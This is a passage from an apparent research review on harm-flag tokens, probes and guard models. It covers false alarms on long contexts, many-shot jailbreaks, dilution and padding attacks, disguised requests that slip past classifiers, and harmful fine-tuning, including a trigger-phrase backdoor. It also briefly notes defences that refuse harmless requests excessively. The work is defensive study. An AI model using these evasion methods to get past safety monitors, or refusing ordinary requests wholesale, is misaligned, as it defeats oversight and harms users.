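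Among the probes that Kramár and colleagues tested, false alarms grew by very different amounts on long prompts. They set every probe's threshold on short prompts and then applied it to harmless coding requests padded with software code. One probe adds up 20 scores, each from the token that scores highest on it. Its false alarm rate was 1.12% on short harmless prompts and 82.14% on long ones. If each stretch of text had the same independent chance of causing a false alarm, that rise would correspond to text about 150 times as long. A similar probe with fewer scores went from 0.3% to 7.76%, which would correspond to text only about 27 times as long. Both probes were given the same prompts, so length alone can't explain the difference. The added code may also have contained material that looked like an attack, which would raise false alarms too.

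### Scoring passages instead of single tokens

It is common to use an any-token rule, which counts a text as unsafe if a guard triggers at any point. *NExT-Guard* (2026) uses this rule to compare guards that check text as a model writes it. McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, point out that taking the maximum over tokens pushes a probe towards the most extreme token in a text. This may help when a few specific words make the text dangerous, but it also lets one odd token decide the result.

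One remedy is to flag a text only after two suspicious tokens in a row. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses this rule in its evaluation to prevent spurious flags, and *Predict, Don't React* (2026) adopts it for another guard. If tokens were independent and p = 0.00001, two false alarms would be adjacent in only about one in 100,000 texts of 100,000 tokens. If each false alarm instead had a 50% chance of being followed by another, the any-token rule would raise a false alarm in 39% of such texts, and the two-token rule in 22%. Clustering therefore reduces false alarms under the any-token rule but makes the two-token rule a much weaker remedy.

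A detector can also combine evidence from several tokens. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a detector that reads a model's internal layers and can carry evidence forward from one token to the next. This version detected harmful responses better than one that judged each token alone, which may miss risk that emerges from how tokens relate to one another. Cunningham and colleagues average their probe's scores over 16 tokens during training, so that a single stray score can't cause a whole exchange to be flagged. In use, they replace this with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it requires storing only one number.

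The length of the average matters a great deal, as the results from Kramár and colleagues show:

| How the probe combines token scores | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over the whole prompt | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Sum of 20 single-token maximums | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
| Highest value of a running average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
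| Highest 10-token weighted average | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |

A mean over the whole prompt almost never raises a false alarm on long text, but it also misses nearly every attack. A harmful request of 200 tokens makes up about 0.02% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it hardly moves the mean. The running average in the table gives half its weight to the latest token, so one spike can raise it enough to cause a false alarm. On harmless multi-turn conversations about security, its false alarm rate was 75.41%.

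The probe with a 10-token window did well on both kinds of long prompt, although it was trained only on short ones. The window combines an isolated spike with nine ordinary scores, but a harmful passage longer than ten tokens can fill it with high scores. The probes also differ in other ways, including how they process activations before scoring them, so the window may not fully explain the result.

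A provider could average a flag's log-probability over ten tokens in the same way, if the flag stays likely for that long. The experiment with 50 conversations is somewhat encouraging, since Xhonneux and colleagues reported the average as well as the maximum and saw no decline. But flag training focuses on the start of an answer. Deep in an answer, the flag's probability might rise only briefly, and averaging would then hide a correct detection along with the false alarms.

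### Thresholds that depend on length

A provider can also make the threshold stricter for longer texts. If false alarms on different tokens are independent, keeping the false alarm rate at 0.1% per conversation requires a per-token rate p of about 0.001/n, where n is the number of tokens. This allows one false alarm per 2 million tokens for a 2,000-token conversation and one per 100 million for a 100,000-token conversation. The provider doesn't know in advance how long a conversation will be, so in practice the threshold would have to tighten as the conversation goes on.

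Stricter thresholds miss more harmful text, and this scheme uses the strictest ones late in long conversations, where the flag may already be weaker. An attacker who knew this could pad the conversation before making the harmful request. Averaging over a fixed-size window doesn't create an incentive to pad, because a harmful passage counts the same wherever it appears.

Whichever rule a provider chooses, it can set the threshold by counting how many harmless 100,000-token conversations the detector flags, instead of extrapolating from single tokens. That count already reflects any clustering. Showing that the false-positive rate is below 0.1% takes roughly 3,000 harmless texts, which at that length would total 300 million tokens. A threshold set mostly on short chats may be too loose for long ones. The 50-conversation experiment can't be used to set the threshold because its combined results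 cover only what came after the harmful requests.

False alarms do less harm if flagged conversations go to a second detector. In a month of production traffic, Cunningham and colleagues' first-stage probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more compute, and the full system refused a far smaller share. For long conversations, this setup might save little compute. If the first stage flagged 63% of them, the second would have to process most of the longest texts the provider handles. It could process only the passage around each flag, but it would then miss earlier turns that might explain why the passage is harmless.

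## What do attacks that fill a very long context do to harm detection?

An attacker can fill a prompt with text that weakens a model's refusals and put the harmful request at the end. The experiment with 50 conversations didn't test this, so the evidence comes from studies of refusals and of other detectors. The long text may teach the model harmful behavior through examples, dilute the harmful part with harmless text, or leave the harmful part in a position that the model processes poorly. Each would affect flagging differently from refusal.

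### Many-shot jailbreaking

The best-known attack of this kind is the many-shot jailbreak, described by Anil, Durmus and colleagues in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024). The prompt contains an invented dialogue with many examples of compliance with harmful requests, followed by the real request. On Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, five examples had no effect and 256 worked consistently. The share of harmful answers was still rising in prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens. On a test of malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough to make all five tested models give the harmful answers.

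The attack exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Anil and colleagues found that its effect follows a power law in the number of examples, n:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C · n^(−α) + K

C sets how unlikely the harmful answer is to begin with, α sets how quickly examples make it more likely, and K is a lower bound on the left-hand side. In-context learning on harmless tasks, such as trivia questions, follows the same kind of curve, so Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* suggests viewing the attack as a special case of in-context learning.

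With invented values of 8 for C, 0.5 for α and 0 for K, a one-word harmful answer has a probability of about 0.03% after one example, 37% after 64 and 61% after 256.

Safety training raised C but left α roughly unchanged, whether the training was ordinary supervised learning, reinforcement learning, or training on many-shot prompts with up to ten examples. If training doubles C in the example above, the attacker needs 256 examples instead of 64 to reach 37%. That helps if the model's context is too short to hold the extra examples, but otherwise it only makes the attack longer. Adding warnings before and after the prompt worked much better. With 205 examples, it cut the attack success rate on one set of requests from 61% to 2%. Anil and colleagues left open how much the warnings would harm ordinary use.

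### Do the examples matter, or only the length?

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Attack success depended mainly on prompt length and much less on the number of examples. On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers weakened refusals more than harmful ones did, and even meaningless filler weakened them.

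The prompts also contained a role-play instruction that pushes a model towards complying, so length alone didn't cause this. With a harmless instruction in its place, the models mostly resisted until the prompts neared the maximum context length.

Differences in the models' training may explain why these results seem to contradict the idea that the model learns from the harmful examples. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks. Kim and colleagues also tested an 8-billion-parameter version from before instruction tuning. Harmful examples made that version comply more and harmless ones didn't, as Anil and colleagues would predict. After instruction tuning, it resisted harmful examples better and harmless ones worse. Meta's training may have stopped the model from copying harmful examples without making its refusals reliable at context lengths that were rare in its training.

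Long contexts can also raise or lower refusal rates. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested agents, meaning models that use tools, on harmful multi-step tasks with prompts padded by up to 200,000 tokens. With random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%. The abstract reports a drop to about 10%, but the results section reports a drop to only half the starting rate. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate.

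The padding also made the agents worse at harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on these fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. A model in that state may refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, or comply without producing anything useful to the attacker. Tests of a flag would have the same problem. The flag might appear less often at 200,000 tokens because the answers no longer contained anything harmful, so a fair test would count only harmful answers.

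### Requests the model has to infer

Long contexts reduce refusals much less when the harmful request is stated outright. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, placed 100 harmful requests inside the text of books and tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On average, 100% of responses were safe with no filler and 95% were safe with 64,000 tokens of it, but Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55%.

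When the models had to infer the harmful aim from scattered pieces of information, 55% of responses were safe without filler and 42% were safe at 64,000 tokens. Having to infer the aim lowered the share of safe responses by 45 percentage points, and the added length lowered it by another 13. These figures overstate how safe the responses were, because Fu and colleagues counted a response as unsafe only if a judge gave it the maximum score for harm.

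The models could usually work out the overall aim from the pieces. In the hardest version at 64,000 tokens, the open model gpt-oss-20b correctly reconstructed all of a set of comparable harmless aims, yet it responded safely to only 40% of the harmful ones. Its written reasoning partly explains this gap. At 16,000 tokens and low reasoning effort, the model put the pieces together but did not recognise the result as harmful in 72.7% of cases. Longer reasoning helped the larger gpt-oss-120b, whose rate of safe responses at 64,000 tokens rose from 12% at low effort to 63% at high effort.

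A flag might work better than a refusal against attacks that fill a very long context, although Fu and colleagues tested only refusals. A model normally decides whether to refuse before it starts the answer, when the harm is still implicit. If it complies, the answer makes the harm explicit, and Xhonneux and colleagues trained their flag on answers like that. The flag would lose this advantage if it depended mostly on the request, and their ordinary jailbreak tests couldn't rule that out.

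### What would hundreds of unflagged examples teach?

A many-shot prompt contains many harmful answers, none with a flag token. The model could therefore learn in context not to flag harmful answers. Models learn the same behavior from harmful fine-tuning, but here it would last only while the prompt is in context.

The power law gives some idea of how strong the effect might be. Suppose the probability of *not* flagging follows the same kind of curve as the harmful answer did, again with α at 0.5 and K at 0, and suppose the probability of flagging is 0.5 after one example. After 256 examples, the probability of flagging would still be about 0.04, far above a threshold of 0.001. Getting it below the threshold would take about 480,000 examples, while the harmful answer in the earlier calculation becomes more likely than not after about 130.

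A flag that starts out weak reaches the threshold much sooner. If its probability after one example is 0.01, it gets there after about 100 examples. The result also depends heavily on α. If α is 1, about 700 examples would suppress even the strong flag. Anil and colleagues measured harmful answers, not flags, so the true curve could look quite different. Still, the calculation suggests that a refusal could fail long before a strong flag does, because the provider can act on a flag even when the model is very unlikely to write it.

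The provider can also check the flag's probability throughout the prompt. An attack built from harmful examples has to include a lot of harmful text, and the model reads the first example before it has seen any pattern to copy. Refusals don't have this advantage because they come only when the model answers. Checking the prompt would take some extra computation, since the software that runs models usually calculates next-token probabilities only where it needs a new token. The flag also might not appear in the prompt at all, because its training covered the model's own answers, and an invented dialogue inside a user's message may not resemble them.

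Harmless filler like the text Kim and colleagues used would give the model nothing in the prompt to flag. It also shouldn't teach the model to ignore harm, because flag training already teaches the model to leave harmless text unflagged.

The closest experiment tested guard models, which are separate language models that label text safe or unsafe. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested six of them on 320 many-shot prompts, which contain many examples. Qwen3Guard detected all of the prompts, but YuFeng-XGuard detected only 10.6%. In 88.1% of cases, YuFeng-XGuard's output wasn't a valid label, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the examples taking over its output. A guard model learns to predict its label as the next token, just as a model can learn to predict a flag token, so this result shows that examples in a prompt can displace a trained safety signal.

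The six guards' average detection rate fell from 93.3% on the shortest many-shot prompts to 39.4% on the longest, which ran to about 58,000 words. When Chen and colleagues split the prompts into short pieces and ran the guards on each piece, detection rose to 100% at every length. Each piece had too few examples to control a guard's output but enough harmful text for the guard to flag. This makes it more plausible that a provider could catch such an attack by reading the flag early in the prompt.

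### Dilution by harmless text

Most of *LongGuard* is about the simpler problem of detecting a short harmful text inside a long harmless one. Chen and colleagues inserted short texts into Wikipedia articles to make documents of 256 to 32,768 words. They ran 13 guard models on these documents, two of them at two levels of strictness. The detection rate fell by 50 percentage points on average between the shortest and longest documents. The share of harmless texts that the guards correctly passed changed by about one point.

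To test whether length itself caused the drop in detection, the researchers also filled the documents with copies of the harmful text. Detection then fell from 85% to 68%, compared with a fall from 76% to 25% when the filler was harmless, so dilution of the harmful text by harmless text explains most of the loss. Detection also fell with other kinds of filler. With real chatbot conversations, the average for six guards fell from 69% to 27%, which was worse than with software code or Chinese text.

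Attention is part of the explanation. A guard makes its decision at the last token of its input, and the share of that token's attention going to the harmful text fell by a factor of three to five from the shortest documents to the longest. The fall was smaller than the 128-fold growth in length, apparently because a few attention heads specialise in finding harmful text. The top 5% of heads accounted for 28% to 52% of the attention the harmful text received. The drop still shrank the gap between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits, and many decisions flipped.

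Chen and colleagues then hid parts of the long documents from the guards. Detection rose from 48% to 70% when only the harmful text was visible, but fell to 24% when only an equal amount of random filler was visible. Shortening the input therefore helps only if the harmful part stays in.

A flag should suffer less from dilution than these guards do, because a guard makes one decision after reading everything, whereas the flag has a new probability at each token of the answer, right next to the harmful words. The 2,000-token experiment gives this some support, since Xhonneux and colleagues found no decline in the flag's detection. Their longest conversations exceeded 1,024 words, the length at which the guards' average detection rate had already fallen to 61%, from 73% at 256 words. If the flag were as sensitive to dilution, the experiment had a reasonable chance of showing a decline. But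 the harmful request always came last, directly before the answer, where filler could interfere least with detection.

Qwen3Guard-Stream judges text token by token, as a flag does, but in its strict setting its detection rate fell from 85% to 18%. The rate for its ordinary counterpart, which gives a single verdict on the whole text, fell from 88% to 33%. Judging locally therefore isn't enough to prevent dilution. The streaming guard's losses also differed a lot between prompts and answers, so the combined figure may not represent how well it monitors answers, which is what matters for a flag.

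Some guards lost much less than others. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard fell from 84% to 69%, while WildGuard fell from 86% to nearly zero, so the average for guards doesn't reliably predict how well a flag would work in any particular model.

### Where the harmful text sits

Models often use information in the middle of a long text less well than information at either end. In the prompts that Chen and colleagues tested, guards detected harmful text at the beginning or end more often than in the middle. The difference grew from about 7 percentage points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384 words. In answers, guards detected harmful text most easily at the start, and no more easily at the end than in the middle.

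Position matters more in some tasks than in others. Fu and colleagues found little sign that it affected whether models refused an aim they had to infer. For two of the agents that Hadeliya and colleagues tested, padding after the task description did more damage than padding before it, probably because it separates the instructions from the point where the agent starts work.

That distance could weaken a refusal, because the model has to use a request that may be tens of thousands of tokens back. When the model writes a harmful answer, the flag comes right after the harmful text, wherever the request was. The request's position could still matter if the flag relies on it, and so could the position of the harmful text within the answer. Flag training concentrated on the first part of each answer, so the flag had the least training on text near the end of a long answer. The guards' weaker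 results late in answers suggest that harmful text there is hard for other detectors to catch too.

### Should a detector see the prompt?

Sharma and colleagues built an output classifier that reads only the model's answer, and they report that it mitigates many-shot jailbreaking. The hundreds of examples in the prompt may get the model to comply, but they can't serve as examples for the classifier or dilute the text it reads, because it never sees the prompt. Sharma and colleagues also generated long-context and multi-turn attacks automatically and added them to the classifiers' training data.

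However, Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past a classifier that doesn't see the prompt by having the model answer in disguised language that looked innocent on its own. Other attackers got past the input classifier by scattering a request through a long harmless text. These methods made the model less capable. Two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. An attacker who found a less disruptive disguise would lose less of the model's capability.

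Cunningham and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. Paid testers found two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts against it, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older design. A vulnerability counts as serious if the attack obtains detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The new rate is about half the old one, but the old rate would have produced only about four serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, so the difference could easily be luck. The later system, which combines a linear probe with an exchange classifier, had one in about 198,000 attempts. That count is also small, though the testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system.

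A long prompt can also affect a classifier that reads it. Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with classifiers on recorded jailbreaks, but they cut the data off at 20,000 tokens, so the comparison doesn't cover prompts nearly as long as the 70,000-token ones in the many-shot experiments.

Like an exchange classifier, the model predicts a flag with the whole conversation in its context. This should help with disguised answers, since the model has to understand a disguise to write in it. But whatever the attacker has put in the context can also influence the flag. A provider could try to limit that influence and still catch disguised answers by running the model again on just the latest request and the finished answer, then reading the flag a second time. This would remove the examples and padding, but the model would have to process the answer twice.

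Chen and colleagues' method splits a long text into pieces of 64 to 512 words and flags the whole text if any piece looks unsafe. On the main benchmark, it raised the six guards' average F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, from 65% to 82%. But it also raised the false alarm rate from 17% to 29%. More pieces mean more chances of a false alarm, just as more tokens do under an any-token rule. Both false alarm rates are far too high for ordinary traffic unless a flag leads only to a further check.

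### Monitors that judge partial answers

Streaming monitors try to stop a harmful answer before the model finishes it. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) trained one on 29,000 prompts and answers with a label for each word. After the monitor had read an average of 18% of each answer, its F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers averaged more than 0.95 (macro F1).

Harmful answers in the dataset average about 416 words, so this result is about early detection, not length. The monitor's stopping rule might work badly on long answers. It counts the tokens it flags as harmful and stops the answer when the count reaches a preset limit, however far apart those tokens are. Suppose the limit is five and the monitor wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000. A harmless 400-token answer would almost never reach the limit, but a harmless text of 100,000 tokens would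 contain ten flagged tokens on average and usually be cut off. Counting only the flagged tokens in a recent window would avoid this.

Li and colleagues found that harmful words were spread roughly evenly through the answers in their training data, so their monitor was trained on harmful words at every depth. Similar labels could help train a flag on the later parts of answers, where the random insertion points rarely fall.

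### What training on long prompts changes

The clearest evidence on long training data comes from the Gemini probes. Training an attention probe on long prompts removed nearly all of its misses on long attacks but took far more compute. Kramár and colleagues also looked for solutions that needed less compute, partly by using AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches automatically for better programs, to design new probes. The table compares some of their detectors on long prompts and on short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories to disguise them.

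| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long prompts | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe, short training | 87.88% | 0.0% | 43.39% |
| Attention probe, long training | 1.34% | 1.17% | 35.50% |
| AlphaEvolve probe, short training | 4.76% | 1.72% | 27.61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.06% | 0.7% | 20.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a prompt | 55.41% | 0.2% | 41.76% |

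The AlphaEvolve probe was trained only on short prompts, but it did nearly as well on long attacks as the probe trained on long ones. A well-designed probe can therefore do without most of the long training data. A provider has fewer ways to redesign a flag, because the model's own architecture determines how it combines information across a long text. The provider can change how it combines the flag's probabilities, but if the model stops producing a signal at 100,000 tokens, only further training is likely to restore it.

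Disguised attacks remained a problem for every detector in the table. Training on long contexts only reduced the share that the attention probe missed from 43% to 36%. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best but still missed about a fifth. An attacker who can't get past a detector with length alone can still try disguise, and may combine the two.

Flag training could include harmful answers late in long conversations, and many-shot prompts in which the model must flag the last answer even though the earlier ones have no flag. Anil and colleagues' training on prompts with up to ten examples made harmful answers less likely at first, but adding more examples to the prompt still raised their likelihood about as fast as before the training. To check whether flag training had worked, a developer would therefore need to test the flag on prompts with many more examples than the training used, and measure how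 quickly the probability of a flag falls as the number of examples grows.

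## What happens to the flag when the model is trained on harmful examples?

Nobody appears to have published a fine-tuning attack on a model that already has the red flag merged into its weights. Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned the original Llama model on about 100 harmful examples and attached the flag module afterwards, which tests whether a provider can add the flag back. If a provider offers fine-tuning on a model that already flags harmful text, the customer's training could change the flagging behaviour. That effect has to be estimated from the mathematics of fine-tuning and from attacks on similar defences.

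### How few examples remove refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that harmful fine-tuning needs few examples. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo (through OpenAI's fine-tuning service) and Llama-2-7b-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, going through the examples five times. They then gave the models 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5.

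| Harmful examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

The ten-example attack cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service and took only five weight updates on Llama. At the learning rate used for Llama, five updates can change any one weight by only about 0.00025, so the effect must come from tiny changes to many of the model's 7 billion weights.

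Later results are similar. In one test from *GradShield* (2026), harmful fine-tuning without a defence raised the attack success rate from 4% to 100%. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews earlier work in which adding a small percentage of harmful examples to a harmless training set weakened safety. It also describes cheap LoRA attacks on Llama 2 chat models of up to 70 billion parameters. A 2026 attack on Llama 3.1, covered below, undid extra refusal training with about 160 examples.

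Fine-tuning can make a model give more harmful answers even when the training data contains nothing harmful. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples that trained the model to be obedient but contained no harmful content, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them. Training on these examples raised the share of maximally harmful answers to 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama. One pass through Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions, raised the share from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama.

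An attacker can also hide the damage behind a trigger phrase. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples that contained a trigger phrase and 100 refusals that didn't. The resulting model gave maximally harmful answers to 4.2% of harmful requests without the trigger and 63.3% of those with it. If an attacker could suppress a flag in the same way, a provider who tested the flag after each customer's training might find nothing wrong.

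### How unflagged answers push the flag down

Fine-tuning minimises −log p(y) at each token y of a harmful answer. The derivative of this loss with respect to the flag's logit is the flag's current probability, so each step of gradient descent lowers the logit by that probability times the learning rate. The logit falls 800 times as much when the flag's probability is 0.8 as when it is 0.001.

The attacker's training can reduce the loss a lot by weakening a strong flag, but hardly at all by weakening a faint one. If the flag has a probability of 0.8, all the other tokens share the remaining 0.2, which adds about 1.6 to the loss on the attacker's next word. A flag at 0.001 adds only about 0.001.

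For a rough idea of the speed, suppose that only the flag's logit moves, and that it falls at a rate equal to the flag's probability p. Then

dp/dt = −p²(1 − p)

One factor of p comes from the size of the push. The remaining p(1 − p) comes from the softmax, where a given fall in the logit takes less off a small probability than off a middling one. The time to fall from p₀ to p₁ is

t = G(p₁) − G(p₀), where G(p) = 1/p + ln((1 − p)/p)

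Falling from 0.2 to 0.1 takes about 6 units of training (12.2 − 6.4), and falling from 0.2 to 0.001 takes about 1,000. The number of examples in a unit depends on the learning rate and on how the software groups examples into batches.

Refusals fade much sooner than the flag under the same rule. If the first word of a model's refusals has an initial probability of 0.99, that probability falls to 0.1 after about 16 units. By then, a flag that started at 0.2 would still be at about 0.05, 50 times the threshold Xhonneux and colleagues used for Llama. In this simple case, the model would comply with most harmful requests long before the flag's probability fell below that threshold.

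### Why real training may be faster

Real training also raises the logit of the attacker's next word. If that word and the flag shared all the probability, the word's logit would rise as fast as the flag's fell, and the flag's probability would fall to 0.001 in about 500 units instead of 1,000.

The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, could matter much more. Adam, which is widely used for language models, divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, so a weight with small, steady gradients can move about as fast as one with large gradients. The flag token has its own row of weights in the model's final layer. When the attacker's data never contains the flag, this row's gradient is always proportional to the flag's probability. As that probability falls, the gradients shrink, but Adam scales them back up.

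With perfect rescaling, the flag's logit would fall by the same amount at every step. The table compares this with the simple case above. The two columns use different units, so values can be compared only within a column.

| Change in probability | Push proportional to probability | Steps of fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| Flag, from 0.2 to 0.1 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Flag, from 0.2 to 0.01 | 98 | 3.2 |
| Flag, from 0.2 to 0.001 | 1,000 | 5.5 |
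| First word of a refusal, from 0.99 to 0.1 | 16 | 6.8 |

With steps of fixed size, the flag reaches 0.001 slightly before the refusal falls to 0.1, so the flag no longer outlasts the refusal. Real attacks probably fall between the two columns. With its usual settings, Adam averages squared gradients over roughly the last 1,000 updates. In an attack of a few dozen updates, that average still includes the large early gradients, which makes the later steps smaller.

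Many LoRA attacks don't change the flag's row of the unembedding matrix, because they only adapt the model's middle layers. The flag's logit can then change only through the activations that feed into it. All tokens share the weights that produce those activations, and harmful fine-tuning changes these weights mainly to make the attacker's words more likely. The gradients from the attacker's words can be large even when the gradient on the flag's own logit is tiny.

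Training on harmful examples could strengthen or weaken the flag as a side effect. Weakening is more likely if the flag relies on the same internal signal as refusal. A shared signal is one possible reason that ablating refusal also defeated the flag on Mistral and Phi-3.5. Any weakening would probably extend to requests outside the attacker's data, as the loss of refusals did in Qi and colleagues' experiments.

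### How much a low threshold helps

A lower threshold gives the provider more time before training pushes the flag's probability below it. If each training step lowers the logit in proportion to that probability, a flag that starts at 0.2 takes ten times as long to reach Llama's threshold of 0.001 as to reach Mistral's threshold of 0.01. If each step lowers the logit by a fixed amount, it takes only 1.7 times as long.

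An any-token rule also helps, because the attacker's training then has to weaken the flag at every position in the answer.

A provider could lower the threshold further after a customer's training. The flag might have a probability of 0.0001 in harmless text, and in the simple case its probability in harmful text would take about 10,000 units to fall that far. Until then, some threshold would still separate harmful text from harmless text. But the flag's probability occasionally spikes in harmless text, and the provider would have to measure false alarms again for each customer's model.

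Restricting who can use the flag token gives less protection. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) assumes that attackers can't put the reset token in a prompt or adjust its probability directly. A similar rule for training data would stop an attacker from adding flags to harmless examples to cause false alarms, but it wouldn't stop harmful fine-tuning, whose data contains no flags. The paper acknowledges that someone with the weights could break the model's safety by fine-tuning on unsafe data.

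By the same reasoning, the ten obedience examples should weaken the flag less than ten harmful ones would. The obedience examples are harmless, and the flag's probability is already close to zero in harmless text, so training on them barely lowers it. Any weakening of the flag would have to come through the shared weights.

### How long similar defences lasted

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, attacked a defence that, like flag training, connects the model's recognition of harm to what the model writes. Flag training connects harm to a token instead of a refusal. They first found a harm direction and a refusal direction in the model's activations by subtracting the average activations on one set of texts from those on another. They then trained a LoRA module to make both directions active on harmful text and neither active on harmless text. The training covered the end of the request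 and the first 32 tokens of the answer.

HARC worked well against ordinary jailbreaks. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the average harm score over four attacks from 0.43 to 0.09, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model also refused fewer harmless requests than before.

Chua and colleagues then fine-tuned the defended model, and models with other defences, on harmful requests and answers. Circuit breakers train a model to move its activations on harmful text away from their usual values. RepBend also changes how the model represents unsafe text, but its loss covers all layers. The table's last column shows how often each model, before this fine-tuning, refused harmless requests from XSTest, a test of excessive caution.

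| Defence | Result of harmful fine-tuning | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | Gone after roughly 160 examples | 23.9% |
| HARC | Gone after roughly 160 examples | 3.5% |
| Circuit breakers | Held partly to about 400 examples | 11.3% |
| RepBend | Attack success stayed at zero | 87.8% |

RepBend's result isn't evidence of a durable defence because, as Chua and colleagues themselves point out, a model that refuses nearly everything will get a perfect score on any test that counts only harmful answers.

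They explain the other results by how much of the model each defence changes. HARC changes only a small part of the activations, which helps preserve the model's abilities but leaves an attacker little to undo. Circuit breakers change the activations more broadly at two layers. If this explanation is right, harmful fine-tuning could probably remove the flag easily too, since flag training is designed to change only the flag's probability.

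But results from one model and four defences are inconclusive, because the defences also differ in other ways. Circuit breakers disrupt the model's processing of harmful text, so an attacker may have to restore both its willingness and its ability to write a coherent harmful answer. The attack data may also have been unusually effective against HARC, because Chua and colleagues took it from the texts they had used to find HARC's directions in the answer.

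A flag may well last longer than 160 examples, because HARC fails as soon as the model writes a harmful answer, whereas a flag can still work at a probability of 0.001. The attack test measured only what the model wrote, so the harm direction may still have been active after the model stopped refusing.

### Harm tags after harmless fine-tuning

The closest test of a model trained to flag harm with a special token used harmless data for the later fine-tuning. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model from scratch and inserted a harm tag at random positions in unsafe passages of its training text. When the model writes, the software considers several continuations at each step and discards the half in which the tag is most likely to come next.

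Maini and colleagues compared a model that learned the harm tag in pretraining with one that learned it only during later instruction tuning, which they describe as the approach of Xhonneux and colleagues. They then fine-tuned both models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Afterwards, the attack success rate was about 8% for the first model and about 30% for the second. They conclude that harm tags learned through fine-tuning are brittle.

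The timing of the tag probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The 8% model also seems to have had other safety material in its pretraining data, including rewritten versions of unsafe text, refusals and moral lessons, while the model it is compared with had standard pretraining. In a separate comparison without the tag, that material cut the attack success rate after GSM8K training from 38.8% to 20.0%.

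Attack success also doesn't show what happened to the tag's probability. The late-tag model may have stopped refusing while still giving the tag a high probability in harmful text. The search method can also hide damage to the tag because, like AUROC, it depends only on ranking, not on a fixed threshold.

Training on mathematics problems may also reduce safety more than training on most other harmless data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* cites earlier work that found harmless examples reduced safety most when they used lists, bullet points or mathematical formats.

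### Guard models after harmless fine-tuning

A customer who fine-tunes a chat model can't normally change a separate guard model, because the provider keeps its weights. But the provider may fine-tune the guard to suit a field such as medicine or law. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is safe by training three guards for three passes over 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples.

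On 20 harmful prompts, Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell from 85% to 0%, and WildGuard's fell from 35% to 5%. Llama Guard 3's rose from 5% to 15%, a difference of two prompts.

Hossain and colleagues scored these outputs by looking for keywords that indicate refusal or compliance. This is an odd way to test guards, which are mainly meant to label text, and 90% of Llama Guard 3's outputs fell into neither category even before the training. The low starting rates for two of the guards probably reflect the scoring more than how well those guards detect harm.

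Granite Guardian's failure looks more like a general breakdown than a loss of the concept of harm. After training, all its outputs were ambiguous, a category Hossain and colleagues describe as off-topic and incoherent. The distance between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts was exactly zero. Fewer than 200 small updates would be unlikely to make those averages identical, so a numerical error in the run is also possible.

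WildGuard's results are easier to interpret. After the training, its activations still separated harmful from harmless prompts about as well as before, relative to the spread within each group, even though it refused less often. Hossain and colleagues also tested it on four sets of harmful requests, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The overall attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. It increased on all four sets, including from 14% to 27% on AdvBench and from 6.2% to 9.4% on HarmBench. They didn't report how often WildGuard correctly labelled harmful text before and after the training, which a provider would need to know to keep using it as a detector. They also didn't test training on harmful data.

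## Can the flag be restored by adding its weights back after the attack?

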